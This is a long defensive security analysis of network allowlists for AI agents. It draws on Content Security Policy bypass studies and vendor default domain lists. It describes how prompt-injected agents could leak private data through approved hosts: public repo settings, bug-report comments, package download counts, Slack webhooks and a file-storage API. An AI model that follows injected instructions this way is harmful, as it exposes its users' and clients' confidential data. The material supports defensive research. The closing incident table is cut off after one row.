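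Code repositories are the most awkward case because a project's address usually doesn't show who can read it. On the invented code host from earlier, code.example/firm/tool could be private or open to everyone, depending on a setting stored on the host. A proxy that reads the full address still can't determine which without querying the host, and the setting may change later. If the agent's credential allows it to change that setting, an injected instruction could cause the agent to make a private project public. That request would expose everything in the project but contain no private data, so a filter that scans outgoing traffic for secrets would not catch it.

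Comments are harder to restrict when replying to strangers is part of the agent's job. Suppose the firm's agent handles bug reports on a public project. The attacker files a report with hidden instructions, and the agent answers with a comment that includes a client's ledger. The firm meant the agent to use that host, account, function and page, so only the text of the comment is wrong. A rule about recipients could keep private data out of the comment only by stopping any agent that has read such data from posting in public.

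Permitted and dangerous uses may be easier to separate for package registries, because most agents need to download packages and few need to publish them. Publishing normally requires a credential, so an agent without one would need the attacker's, as in the attack that used the attacker's own account. If the registry accepts uploads at a separate host, the allowlist can leave that host out. Otherwise, a decrypting proxy can allow only the HTTP methods meant for fetching data. A small leak may remain if the registry publishes download counts. An attacker could publish one package for each letter and position in a short secret, have the agent download the ones that spell it, and read the secret from the counts. This could work for a password, although other people's downloads would add noise and the method is far too slow for a ledger.

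A public post is also harder to undo than an upload to a private account, because search engines, mirrors and subscribers may have copies by the time the victim deletes it.

### Why paths help less than they seem to

An allowlist can include parts of a host instead of the whole host. CSP's second version added paths for this purpose because lists of bare domains were too coarse. An entry that ends in a slash, such as code.example/our-team/, covers everything in that folder, and an entry without the final slash covers only that exact path.

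A path limit works for requests that the page sends directly, but it stops applying after a redirect. In a test that Mozilla runs on Firefox, the browser has to block a script that the page requests from a path outside the policy, but load a script from such a path if an approved address redirected to it. WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, has tests for the same rule covering images, frames, stylesheets and data requests made by scripts. According to West, both Chrome and Firefox followed the rule by July 2015.

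The rule exists because of a privacy problem that Homakov found and described in *Using Content-Security-Policy for Evil* (2014), in which a website attacks its own visitor. Any website can send a browser a policy, and the browser reports back when something on the page breaks that policy. At the time, Chrome also checked paths after redirects.

Suppose a social network has an address, social.example/me, that redirects each logged-in user to their own profile, such as social.example/id12345. A malicious site can use this redirect to find out which user is visiting. It loads social.example/me as an image, under a policy that allows that address and the profiles numbered 1 to 10,000. If the visitor's profile is outside that range, the browser blocks the redirect and sends the site a report. If no report arrives, the profile is within the range. The site can test many ranges at once in separate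 frames, split the matching range into ten, and repeat until one number is left.

For a network with a million users, the first round uses 100 frames and narrows the range to 10,000 users. Four more rounds of ten frames each narrow it to 1,000, 100, 10 and then 1, for a total of 140 frames. Homakov thought the attack would take too long against the social network VK, which had over 100 million accounts, but would be realistic on smaller sites. Turning off the reports would not have solved the problem, because a page can also detect whether an image request went through.

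W3C's solution was to ignore the path after a redirect. Every profile on social.example then gives the same result, which reveals nothing about the number. The browser still checks the host, so a site can detect that a visitor was redirected to a host outside its policy. In August 2014 West wrote that the group had no good way to prevent this and had accepted it as a reasonable compromise. Dropping the host check too would have stopped this leak, but it would have allowed the route through open redirects that he had warned about in February.

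This privacy protection lets attackers use redirects to get around path limits. In an example from Weichselbaum and colleagues, a policy allows all of example.org but only one script file on partially-trusted.org. If example.org has an open redirect, an attacker can use it to load any other script from partially-trusted.org. Any approved address that redirects will work, and large sites have many, partly because login systems depend on them. Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that path restrictions "cannot be relied upon as a security mechanism in CSP". They were concerned with scripts coming in, but browsers use the same matching for requests that carry data out, and the address in a redirect can include private text.

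Restricting paths as well as hosts would have helped only partly against EchoLeak. A policy that listed the folders holding Teams' icons would have blocked a direct request to the preview function, so the attacker would have needed an approved address that redirected to it. But if the Copilot page had needed Teams previews, the policy would have had to include the preview function's path. It would not have checked the query string, which contained the attacker's address and determined where the function sent the data.

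Outside the browser, a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't enforce path limits, because encryption hides the path. A decrypting proxy can enforce them, including after a redirect. CSP ignores paths after a redirect so that a malicious website can't write a policy that reveals where its visitors were redirected. A proxy doesn't need this exception, because an administrator writes its rules and the agent's tools can already see where redirects lead.

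The table assumes that the host itself is on the list.

| Request | CSP with paths | Decrypting proxy that checks paths | Proxy without decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to an unlisted path | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Unlisted path reached through a redirect from an approved address | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Relay or public page at a listed path | Allows | Allows | Allows |

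A path limit is therefore most useful when different people control different folders on one host, and when either a decrypting proxy checks every request or no approved address redirects. The clearest example is a shared storage host, where the path or subdomain identifies the tenant, but a company's own website can be another. W3C's *Consider allowing relative paths (to 'self') in source productions* (2014) records a request from Craig Francis for a simple way to restrict scripts to a site's /js/ folder. An attacker who found a flaw in the site's publishing software might be able to put a file in /uploaded-images/ but not in /js/.

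The proxy and the server also have to interpret paths the same way. W3C's procedure splits a path at its slashes before decoding any encoded characters. A server that decodes first could treat an encoded slash as a real one. If the path also contains "..", which usually means the folder above, the server could follow it out of the approved folder and into a stranger's, while the proxy still treats the request as within the approved folder.

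## What the Content Security Policy studies measured

Each attack described so far shows that one allowlist failed. To find out how often allowlists fail, researchers have to collect and test many of them. They can do this for Content Security Policy because a website sends its policy to every visitor, including a search engine's crawler.

Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google took their policies from one of the company's search indexes, which held about 106 billion web addresses on a billion host names, all crawled within about 20 days. About 3.9 billion of the addresses (3.7%) came with a policy. Many policies were copies, because shops that run the same software often send the same policy. About 1 million of the roughly 1.7 million hosts with CSP ran one of five e-commerce applications, and small shops on Alibaba accounted for more than 600,000. The researchers therefore replaced random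 values with placeholders, put the parts of each policy in a fixed order, and counted identical policies once, which left 26,011 distinct policies.

The researchers then checked whether each policy would still protect a site if an attacker could insert text into its pages. A flaw that allows this usually leads to cross-site scripting (XSS), in which the inserted text contains a script and the visitor's browser runs it as if it came from the site. The script can read what the page shows and act in the visitor's name. They counted a policy as bypassable if the attacker could run a script despite it.

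### Two harmless functions that defeat a list

A list of script hosts works only if none of those hosts serves a script that does what an attacker wants. The researchers tested for two common functions that break this condition.

One is JSONP, an old method of sharing data between websites. Browsers normally prevent a page from reading data on another site's server, but they do let it load scripts from there, so JSONP wraps the data in a script. Suppose a page has a function called showWeather that displays a forecast. The page loads a script from this address:

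```
https://weather.example/today?callback=showWeather
```

The server answers with one line of code:

```
showWeather({"temperature": 14})
```

The browser runs the line, which passes the temperature to the page's function. The server took the name showWeather from the request, and many servers will copy whatever they find in that position. An attacker who can insert text into a site whose policy lists weather.example can add a script tag with the same address, but with their own code in place of the function name. The server sends that code back at the start of its reply, and the browser runs it because it came from a listed host. The attacker doesn't need an account with the weather service or have to break into it.

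To find such functions, the researchers searched the index for addresses with a parameter called callback, cb, json or jsonp. They changed the parameter's value, requested the address again, and checked whether the new value came back at the start of the reply. They found JSONP on 194,908 domains. About 39% of the bypasses let an attacker run any code. The rest let an attacker call only functions already on the page, which the researchers regarded as equally harmful in real applications.

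The other function is storing a copy of AngularJS, a popular library for building interactive pages. AngularJS lets developers write small formulas between double curly brackets in the text of a page, and it replaces each formula with its result. Without the library, a formula is plain text, which CSP does not restrict. If any listed host stores a copy of AngularJS, an attacker can insert a script tag that loads it, along with a formula that runs code of their choice. This works even if the site doesn't use AngularJS itself. The researchers recognised the library by a distinctive piece of its source code and found it on 101,330 domains.

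Neither function is a flaw in the host. The weather service gives out public data, and the library host gives out a public file. Weichselbaum and colleagues point out that the owners have no reason to change these functions and may not know that another site's policy depends on them. The same was true of Bing's image search in the SearchLeak attack. The researchers also describe content they did not search for, such as error messages that repeat part of the request and files that users have uploaded. Browsers sometimes run these as scripts too, so the true number of unsafe hosts was probably higher.

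### Separate figures for separate faults

The paper's abstract reports that 94.72% of distinct policies were bypassable. That figure covers every kind of fault, not just those in host lists. The table shows each kind separately, and its rows do not add up to the total because a policy can have several faults at once.

| | All distinct policies | Enforced policies meant to limit scripts | Strict policies |
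|---|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | 26,011 | 22,425 | 2,437 |
| Allow inline scripts | 84.38% | 87.63% | 0% |
| Allow scripts from any host | 22.12% | 21.48% | 0% |
| Do not restrict plug-ins | 12.04% | 9.4% | 14.28% |
| List an unsafe host | 75.81% | 79.17% | 41.65% |
| Bypassable for any reason | 94.72% | 94.68% | 51.05% |

An inline script is code written directly into a page. If a policy allows inline scripts, an attacker can write one and ignore the host list. This was the most common fault, and it can occur whether or not the listed hosts are safe.

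Unsafe hosts appeared in 75.81% of policies, and 84.38% of policies allowed inline scripts. The two shares add up to 160%, so at least 60% of all policies had both faults. For most policies with an unsafe host, removing that host would therefore not have kept the attacker out.

The strict policies are a better test because they allowed neither inline scripts nor scripts from arbitrary hosts, and so depended on their lists. Only 2,437 policies, about 9%, were this strict. Of these, 1,015 (41.65%) listed a host with an unsafe function. Attackers could bypass another 229 without such a function, mostly because those policies did not restrict plug-ins such as Flash, which brings the bypassable share to 51.05%. Browsers have since dropped Flash, so 41.65% is the more useful figure today.

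The abstract also states that 99.34% of hosts with CSP had policies that offered no benefit against XSS. That figure counts hosts rather than distinct policies, so a few shop templates weigh heavily in it. CSP matters only once someone has found a flaw in a site, and the study did not look for flaws, so none of the percentages measures the share of sites that an attacker could have broken into.

Roth, Backes and Stock (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of Script Gadgets on CSP at Scale*, objected to the AngularJS part of the test because a file that looks like AngularJS may be only an add-on module, which is useless to an attacker. In their own data, a detection tool labelled 2,349 addresses as AngularJS, but the attack worked with only 1,399 of them. The 2016 study used a different detector, so its error rate may have been higher or lower. Errors in the AngularJS findings would make little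 difference to the result, however, because 968 of the 1,015 strict policies with an unsafe host listed one with JSONP, which the 2016 researchers had checked by sending real requests. Even if every AngularJS finding were wrong, about 40% of strict policies would still list an unsafe host.

### What the most popular hosts offered

The most common entry in script lists was www.google-analytics.com, which appeared in 34% of policies, followed by *.googleapis.com in 28%. Of the 15 most common entries, 14 had an unsafe function. Twelve of these gave an attacker a complete bypass. The other two, both for Google Analytics, did so only if the policy also included unsafe-eval, a setting that lets the page run text as code, but 82% of script lists included it. The researchers found no bypass for the remaining entry, connect.facebook.net, but they used only automated searches.

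Nine of the 15 entries, including most of the unsafe ones, belonged to Google, the researchers' employer. Four others belonged to the Russian search company Yandex. An administrator who followed the usual advice to list only hosts run by reputable companies would probably have approved all 15.

Fixing the most popular hosts would not have protected many policies. The ten hosts responsible for the most bypasses were enough to bypass 68% of all policies. If their owners had removed every JSONP function and every copy of AngularJS from those ten, an attacker could still have bypassed 66% through other listed hosts, evidently because most lists with one unsafe host also included another.

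### Longer lists fail more often

The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the longest listed 512. Weichselbaum and colleagues found that very short lists were still quite safe, but they could bypass 94.8% of the policies that listed 12 hosts.

A simple model shows why length matters so much. Suppose that each host has the same chance p of offering an unsafe function, independently of the others. A list of n hosts is safe only if all n of them are, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one unsafe host is therefore

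P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting P(12) to 0.948 gives (1 − p)¹² = 0.052. The twelfth root of 0.052 is about 0.78, so p is about 0.22. In other words, if roughly one host in five is unsafe, nearly every list of 12 will contain one. The same p gives these results for other lengths:

| Hosts on the list | Chance of at least one unsafe host |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 12 | 94.8% |
| 33 | 99.97% |

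The table is an illustration, not a measurement. The hosts on a real list are not independent, since a site that uses one Google service often lists several. The 94.8% may also include policies that failed for other reasons, such as inline scripts, because the researchers' graph labels these policies "trivially bypassable", the same label they use for the total for all faults. If so, the p for hosts alone would be lower. The 52% for three hosts also looks too high given their remark about very short lists.

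The formula is more useful in reverse, to work out how reliable the vetting has to be. For a list of 12 hosts to have a 95% chance of being safe, each host must be safe with probability 0.95 to the power of 1/12, or about 99.6%. That means at most about one in every 235 hosts an administrator approves can be unsafe. Few administrators could vet large services that accurately when they can't see all the functions those services offer.

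The researchers had tried to keep such a list themselves for Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. They allowed only particular paths, which they made as restrictive as they could. By the end of 2015 the list had 15 long paths, at least one of which led to a JSONP function that they could not do without. They replaced the list with nonces, one-time values that mark each approved script.

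### Lists made only of what a site needs

Roth and colleagues tested whether real allowlists fail because people write them carelessly, with wildcards and unnecessary entries. They used data they collected in 2019 from the 10,000 most popular websites.

Roth and colleagues began with the policies that sites actually used, and found only 248 sites with a strict one. For each policy that appeared to list a host with AngularJS, they opened the site in a browser, inserted the text an attacker would insert, and checked whether their code ran. It ran on 24 sites, or about 10% of the 248. This is much lower than the 41.65% in the 2016 study, but Roth and colleagues did not test for JSONP. For AngularJS alone, the 2016 figure was 24% of strict policies, including any false detections.

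Snapchat, one of the 24, had a policy that allowed scripts only from its own site and four Google hosts, a very short list for a large site. One of those hosts, www.gstatic.com, serves reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots, but it also stored a copy of AngularJS. Where the researchers could see affected sites using www.gstatic.com, the sites seemed to need it only for reCAPTCHA or Google's software for casting to a television.

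The researchers then wrote a hypothetical policy for every site, using a program that recorded the scripts each site loaded. If a site used one file from a host, the program listed only that file; if it used more, the program listed the whole host. The researchers also assumed that every site had solved its problem with inline scripts. This produced 8,330 lists with an average of just under ten entries, and each list contained only files and hosts that the site used.

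An attacker could have bypassed 3,441 of these lists, or 41%, using AngularJS alone. In 1,654 cases the attack depended on an open redirect, which cancels a policy's path limits (see the previous section). If we apply the formula above to these lists, treating each as having the average length, p is about 0.05 instead of 0.22. So p depends heavily on what the tester looks for. But 41% is still high for lists that a program had cut down to what each site used.

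These failures come from the other content the allowed hosts serve. Roth and colleagues conclude that a developer who trusts a domain trusts every file on it, and can't realistically find out what those files are. Their own crawler never found AngularJS on www.gstatic.com, and they knew it was there only from a published list. They suggest that companies like Google put such libraries on a separate host, so that a site could allow reCAPTCHA without allowing AngularJS. This would help, but only the host's owner can do it.

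### What has changed since

Policies are now common. According to HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter in the project's 2025 survey of the web, 21.9% of sites had one, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* gives a similar figure for June 2026, when 170,057 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded had a policy. (Report URI sells CSP monitoring.)

As in 2020, most of these policies list few hosts, if any. Three quarters are at most 86 characters long, which is enough for about two host names.

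The policies that do limit scripts have improved a little. Browsers ignore the permission for inline scripts when a policy also has a nonce, and the use of nonces rose from about 1% in 2016 to about 20% in the 2025 survey. The share of script lists that allowed inline scripts also rose, from about 87% to 92%. Between 72% and 80% of the 2025 policies must therefore have allowed inline scripts without a nonce, compared with 88% of the comparable policies in 2016. The comparison is rough because the 2016 study counted each distinct policy once, while the 2025 survey counted every site. Report URI found the permission in only 46.8% of policies, but it also counted the many policies with no script rules.

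Neither survey tested whether the listed hosts were safe, and no one seems to have repeated the 2016 test on that scale. Some evidence suggests that a repeat would still find many unsafe hosts. Of the ten hosts that HTTP Archive found most often in policies, eight match entries in the top 15 from 2016, either by name or through a wildcard. JSONP is also still in use. For *Bypassing CSP with JSONP*, Hyland searched web-crawl data from October 2024 for addresses that looked like JSONP, tested one from each of more than 10,000 domains, and confirmed just over 2,000. He also demonstrates a working one on google.com. His total is not comparable with the 194,908 domains from 2016, because Google's index covered far more of the web and he tried only one address per domain.

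Careful organisations have stopped relying on host lists to control scripts. Report URI's *CSP at Google* names PayPal, Dropbox, Reddit and others whose policies now use nonces. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, counts a script rule as reasonable only if it uses nonces or hashes. Its *Web Mitigation Metrics* explains that research has shown host lists to be mostly ineffective.

### From code coming in to data going out

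These studies tested whether an allowlist keeps hostile code out of a page, while an agent's allowlist has to stop private data from leaving. Both uses assume that a trusted host offers only safe functions, and the studies are strong evidence against that assumption. Hosts run by well-known companies routinely failed the test, as did lists that contained only what a site needed, and neither finding depends on the direction of the traffic.

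The percentages do depend on the direction of data flow, because a host can be unsafe to load scripts from but safe to send data to, or the reverse. A server that only hands out copies of AngularJS defeats a script allowlist, but an agent that sends it a customer file probably reveals nothing to outsiders, since only the operator can read the server's records. Google Analytics was among the least dangerous of the popular hosts in the 2016 test, yet thieves used it to collect stolen card numbers and needed only an account to do so. Someone vetting an agent's allowlist therefore can't rely on the CSP test results for individual hosts.

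One survey, SensePost's *Dress Code* (2023), did count hosts that can receive stolen data. A researcher at the security firm scanned about a million popular websites and found 124,098 with a policy. He then searched those policies for eight outside services that anyone can use to get around them, either to run code or to collect data. Of the sites with a policy, 11,349 (about 9%) listed at least one of these services. Most listed Facebook (7,310 sites) or the website-survey company Hotjar (2,824 sites), both of which can pass stolen data to an attacker's account. He left out Google Analytics, which about 6,000 sites allowed, because other researchers had already covered it.

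The 9% is probably too low an estimate for lists meant to keep data in. It covers only eight services, and most of the sites in the total had no meaningful source list; only 24,793 had a rule about scripts. But SensePost doesn't specify which directive each service appeared in, and some sites may have listed Facebook where it could not receive data. The survey shows that thousands of sites trust a host that anyone can collect data from, but it doesn't provide a reliable failure rate.

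Allowlists probably work less well for agents than for scripts. An attacker trying to bypass a script allowlist needs a host that returns code of the attacker's choosing, which is unusual for a server. Getting data past an agent's allowlist requires only a host that stores or forwards what it receives, and many services exist to store what customers send. An agent can also use more of a host's functions. A script tag can only fetch an address, whereas an agent that runs commands can usually send any method, header and body, including an attacker's key. The attacker also doesn't need to start with a flaw in a website, because agents often read text from strangers as part of their work.

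An agent's list can also be much safer than a typical CSP. If it contains just a private server and a few hosts that only serve files, it may have no route for sending data out. In the formula, p would then be close to zero, and a long list would do little harm. The number of real agent lists like this is unknown.

None of these studies covered the allowlists that companies give their agents, and there may be no measurement of those on a similar scale. Such a measurement would be hard to make. A company's proxy settings are private, so an outsider can examine little beyond the default lists that vendors publish. The test would also be slower. A program can check for JSONP, which has recognisable parameter names, with a single request. To test a host for outgoing data, a researcher would have to open two accounts on it, send marked text from one, look for it from the other, and repeat this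 for every function that accepts input.

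## Why lists grow and go stale

If an allowlist lacks a host that a program needs, the program fails at once. A web page can't load its map, or an agent can't install a library, and someone asks the administrator to add the host. An entry that nobody needs causes no failure, so users almost never ask for its removal. An administrator who guesses that an entry is unused and deletes it may break something that uses it.

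In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) show how often coding agents try to reach hosts that are missing from an allowlist. They gave 12 agents 89 programming tasks on machines with restricted file access, limited privileges and a proxy that allowed 205 host names. The official solutions to the tasks use 30 outside domains, but only nine were on the list. Of the 2,051 runs with complete records, 500 hit at least one blocked host, and those runs averaged 10.5 refused connections.

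The researchers left the other 21 domains off to avoid fitting the list to the test. Only one task became impossible for this reason alone. In every other case, an agent could get an equivalent file from a host already on the list, such as the same statistics packages from a different distributor. For two of the tasks, the researchers ran one agent 100 times with the restrictions and 100 times without. The restrictions still roughly tripled the median cost, almost always because the agent had to build a workaround. A team facing that cost will usually prefer to add the missing domains to the list.

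Tools also add hosts to the list. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, tells customers who use it inside Claude Code's cloud version to keep all of Anthropic's default domains and add CodeRabbit's own. On websites, an advertising script may load more scripts from companies the site's owner has never dealt with, and a strict policy has to list those companies' hosts too. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), which describes restricting nine agents at a healthcare technology company, found that developers also need temporary exceptions while they build something. Those exceptions stay on the list if nobody remembers to remove them.

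Adding entries is also getting easier. Another Anthropic product, which searches medical literature and runs analyses, lets users paste in a list of domains at once. In a recent version of Claude Code's cloud service, a user can store an API key for a host, which lets the agent reach that host even if the allowlist would have blocked it. The service also keeps a separate list for each environment (a saved set of settings for the agent's machine), and administrators can't push one list to every member's environments, so removing an entry across a company may mean finding it in many places.

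Wildcards save the most work. Augment Code's *Network configuration* recommends the single entry `*.augmentcode.com` as the simplest way to make all the company's services work. CodeRabbit prefers exact names, because a wildcard allows access to more of its subdomains than the tool needs. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on code projects, every entry works as a wildcard because an allowed domain includes all its subdomains, according to GitHub's *Network Permissions*.

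A wildcard also approves hostnames that nobody has created yet, so the number of machines it covers grows even when the list doesn't change. On a shared cloud service, it can allow access to a company that the list otherwise excludes. One of the 89 tasks needed model files from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but the proxy blocked the site's own domain. Davidovich and colleagues wrote a solution that downloaded the same files from Hugging Face's older storage at Amazon, which the entry `*.amazonaws.com` allowed.

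### Seven years of website policies

*Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) provides the longest record of how lists change. It uses the Internet Archive, which saves old copies of web pages along with their headers, to recover the Content Security Policies that 10,000 popular sites sent between 2012 and 2018.

The median length of script host lists stayed about the same from year to year, while the longest lists grew until some had more than 200 sources. A steady median doesn't mean that policies stayed strict, because a site that gives up on naming hosts and allows every HTTPS address has a very short list. By the end of 2018, only 421 of the 1,032 sites with an enforced policy were trying to restrict scripts, and nearly 90% of those 421 allowed inline scripts without the safeguards that would have limited them.

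Airbnb's list of allowed script sources grew until it covered most of the web. In November 2014 the company began testing a policy that listed 17 sites that could serve scripts. The policy was in report-only mode, in which browsers report violations but block nothing. By 27 March 2015 the list had grown to 21 sites, and the next day Airbnb allowed scripts from any HTTPS host. It began enforcing the policy on 1 May, switched it off on 9 May, and restored it on 22 May, still with every HTTPS host allowed.

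Over the next two and a half years Airbnb changed the policy 222 times, but only to update hashes, the fingerprints a browser uses to recognise approved inline scripts, and this did not limit hosts. In January 2018 Airbnb enforced a limited list for the first time and gave up after three days. It succeeded on 13 March 2018, more than three years after the first test, and added only two more sites that year. The working list had 33 sites, almost twice as many as the first attempt.

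Roth and colleagues also tried to find out why Airbnb had changed the sites on its list. Changes to the start page explained 10 of 106 cases. Following the page's links took another 106,090 requests to the archive and explained 15 more cases. Airbnb's engineers presumably knew more, but an engineer who inherits a list without notes is in much the same position as the researchers, and will be reluctant to remove an entry whose purpose nobody remembers.

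Many sites never got as far as Airbnb. Of 449 that tested a script policy in report-only mode, 130 (29%) went on to enforce one. Of 63 sites that enforced a policy for at least a month and then dropped it, 15 had a last policy that blocked something the archived pages tried to load. For the other 48, the researchers had to guess the reason from the policies themselves, and 25 of those sites had listed more and more outside hosts before giving up. The researchers think keeping up with these hosts became too much work, which is plausible, but they inferred it from the policies and not from the people who ran the sites.

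GitHub's list had five hosts in November 2013. GitHub stopped using Google Analytics a year later and moved its scripts to its own subdomains until only one entry remained. Reducing its need for outside services was a much bigger change than deleting lines from a policy. Pinterest improved its policy by adopting nonces in 2017, but its list still grew. Modern browsers ignored the listed hosts by then, but older ones would have blocked any script whose host was missing.

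Allowlists need upkeep because an entry can become dangerous after it is added. Of 373 sites that listed domains for scripts, 50 (13%) allowed at least one domain that an attacker could have abused. Sixteen of the domains, on 15 sites, had expired or never had an owner, so an attacker could have bought them and served scripts that those sites would accept. Another 11 sites had mistyped a domain name, and the credit bureau Experian allowed optmster.com, apparently a misspelling, for seven months. On 26 sites, including Dropbox, a listed domain had pointed to a private network address, so an attacker on the visitor's local network could have responded in its place.

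### A new function behind an old name

A careful administrator can watch for expired domains that change owners. But a host can also become unsafe under the same honest company, when that company adds a new function to it.

The condition from the first section depends on P(h), everyone who can read data sent to host h. That set changes over time, so it would be more accurate to write P(h, t). An administrator who vets the host at time t₀ learns at best that

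P(h, t₀) ⊆ T,

where T is the set of trusted recipients. The filter goes on admitting h for as long as the entry stays, and at each later time t the data is safe only if P(h, t) ⊆ T. Nothing about the first check guarantees the second.

Suppose the accounting firm approves convert.example, an invented service that turns spreadsheets into PDFs and returns them to the uploader. Only the operator can read what the service receives, and the firm trusts the operator. A year later, the service adds an option to email the finished PDF to any address. The allowlist entry hasn't changed, but P(h, t) now includes everyone with an email address, and an injected instruction can make the agent send a ledger to the attacker.

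The firm is unlikely to notice the option, because the service would announce it as a convenience for its users, and whoever maintains the firm's allowlist may not be one of them. A periodic clear-out of unused entries wouldn't remove the host either, because the agent uses it every day. An upload function, a public sharing link or a tool that fetches web addresses would have the same effect.

The dates suggest that the Files API attacks are not an example of this, although they did get files out through a storage function on a host already on the list. Simon Willison, posting on the forum Hacker News as simonw (2025), found that Claude's code interpreter could install packages from the network and that Anthropic had already published the list of allowed domains. He linked to his full write-up, dated 9 September 2025. The Files API appears to be older, as Anthropic seems to have released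 it in beta around May 2025. If so, api.anthropic.com could already store files when Claude's sandbox gained network access, and Anthropic overlooked an existing function when it approved the host.

The host has changed in smaller ways since then. Its upload limit has risen from the 30 MB that Embrace The Red cited in October 2025 to 500 MB, so the same allowlist entry now lets a single request carry about 17 times as much data. Three of the host's nine groups of functions were also still in beta in October 2026. Beta functions are usually recent, so someone who vetted api.anthropic.com in 2025 probably vetted a service with fewer functions.

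We don't know how often a new function makes an approved host unsafe. The 2018 archive doesn't show this, because it preserved the policies but not the functions of the hosts they named.

### What agents can reach by default

Claude Code on the web, which runs Claude Code on Anthropic's servers, has the longest of the vendors' default lists examined here. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* listed 202 names, including 14 wildcards, in 17 groups. The 205 names that Davidovich and colleagues used were this list plus three for OpenRouter, which they used to reach the models.

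Eight of the 202 entries do nothing because a wildcard on the list already covers them, as `*.googleapis.com` covers `storage.googleapis.com`. These entries are harmless, but they show that people don't remove narrower entries when they add a wildcard that replaces them.

The table sorts the list by kind and combines some of Anthropic's groups. The third column is a rough count of names where a stranger can open an account and store, publish or collect data. It leaves out home pages, documentation and download servers, even those of services with open registration. Container registries, in the third row, store software in a ready-to-run form.

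| Kind of host | Entries | Open to strangers | Examples of open entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | 6 | 3 | api.anthropic.com, claude.ai |
| Code hosts | 18 | 8 | github.com, gitlab.com |
| Container registries | 13 | 6 | registry-1.docker.io, ghcr.io |
| Cloud platforms | 27 | 7 | `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com` |
| Package managers for programming languages | 78 | 10 | registry.npmjs.org, rubygems.org |
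| Linux distributions | 9 | 1 | launchpad.net |
| Development tools | 29 | 1 | anaconda.org |
| Monitoring services | 11 | 8 | `*.sentry.io`, `*.datadoghq.com` |
| Content delivery and mirrors | 6 | 4 | `*.sourceforge.net` |
| Data formats and agent protocols | 5 | 0 | |
| Total | 202 | 48 | |

About 48 entries, or nearly a quarter, are open in this sense. Another person might count 40 or 60, depending on how they treat registries that take uploads at a separate address. The exact number matters little, because a single open entry breaks the condition. PromptArmor warns about nine commonly approved names and wildcards, and five of them are on this list: two for npm, two for GitHub, and `*.amazonaws.com`.

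The count overstates the risk from open registration on github.com, because Claude Code on the web sends GitHub operations through a separate proxy that limits which projects a session can reach. The list also doesn't cover all traffic. Connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as a company's chat system, send their traffic through Anthropic's servers, and a user can enable one without adding its host to the list.

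Developers use monitoring services on the list, such as Sentry, Datadog, Honeycomb and Statsig, to collect error reports and usage figures from running programs. Each service shows the reports to the customer whose key or identifier came with them. Google Analytics works the same way, which is why card thieves used it. Someone who turns the list on might not expect to find such services there. In July the setting for adding these domains to a custom list described them as the "default list of common package managers", although only 78 of the 202 names were for package managers.

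### Comparing lists without mistaking difference for growth

Two versions of this list, one from July 2026 and one from later that year, show that Anthropic removed some entries. In ten of the 17 groups, which together held 132 entries, it added eight names and removed eight. The removed names belonged to Statsig, Sentry and Datadog, and four of them are among the 48 open entries in the table. Anthropic gives no reason for the change on its page, but the removals closed several possible routes for data to leave.

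Four of the new names are Anthropic's own websites. Three others serve files for Docker and for Java development. At least two of those look like extra download addresses for services already on the list, which fits with dependencies bringing in more hosts. The last is `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`, which covers Cloudflare's storage service. Each customer has a separate subdomain, and the wildcard admits all of them.

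In these ten groups, the number of entries stayed the same between the two versions and the number open to strangers fell, so a vendor that maintains a list can keep it from growing. But two versions a few months apart can't establish a trend.

A difference in length between two products' lists isn't evidence of growth, because the products do different jobs. According to Rehberger, the domain list for Claude's code interpreter was short in October 2025 and included api.anthropic.com, GitHub, npm and PyPI. These are also among the 202 names on the list for Claude Code on the web. The longer list came later, but it belongs to an agent that builds whole software projects and needs more sources.

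Anthropic has also published a firewall template for running Claude Code in a development container, an isolated workspace on the user's own machine. *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, by the security vendor Formal, reports that the template allows eight host names plus GitHub's servers. At least five of these nine entries are for services that anyone can join: npm, Anthropic's API, Sentry, Statsig and GitHub. Formal warns that even a list this short lets an agent leak credentials through npm packages or GitHub gists, which are short notes that users can publish.

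GitHub's own agents start with similar defaults. The Copilot cloud agent's recommended list is on by default and covers Linux package repositories, container registries such as Docker Hub, and the package registries of a dozen programming languages. Agentic Workflows lets a developer add a whole group of hosts by name, so writing "python" or "node" adds everything that language usually needs. These names are convenient, but a developer may not know how many hosts each one adds. GitHub describes the "defaults" group as basic infrastructure only, but in a comment in one of its examples, it describes the same group as including many ecosystems.

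The lists in Maiti's healthcare company are at the other extreme. Agents for research and development could contact only Anthropic's API, GitHub's API and the project-management tool Linear. Agents for daily operations could contact Anthropic's API, Slack's address for incoming messages, and Telegram. These lists are about as short as a useful list can be, and the agents needed every host on them for their work. But anyone, including a stranger to the company, can open an account on all five services.

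Maiti writes that these rules keep a manipulated agent from sending data to arbitrary webhooks, which are web addresses that pass on whatever they receive, for example to a chat channel. The rules do block webhooks on unlisted hosts, but all Slack customers' webhooks share the host hooks.slack.com, and the path determines which company's channel receives the message. An attacker could create a free Slack workspace, set up a webhook, and put its address in a planted instruction. The operations agents' three-host list would let the message through unless another control checked the path.

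## Why vendors meet the same flaw again

An outside administrator has to guess what strangers can do on hooks.slack.com. Anthropic was in a better position to know this about api.anthropic.com, because it runs and documents that host. It still approved the host for Claude's code interpreter and later for Claude Cowork, and in both products researchers used it to send a user's files to a stranger's account. Other vendors have made similar mistakes, often with hosts they run themselves.

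The table lists nine cases from 2025 and 2026. The details for GitHub, Salesforce, Google and the email program Superhuman come from Willison's collection *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, which quotes the researchers who found the flaws. Where the date of the private report isn't known, the table gives a date by which the flaw was public.

| Product | Approved host | Function misused | Reported or public | Vendor's first response | Repair |
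|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's code interpreter | api.anthropic.com | File storage | Reported 25 October 2025 | Closed the report as out of scope | None known before Cowork's launch |
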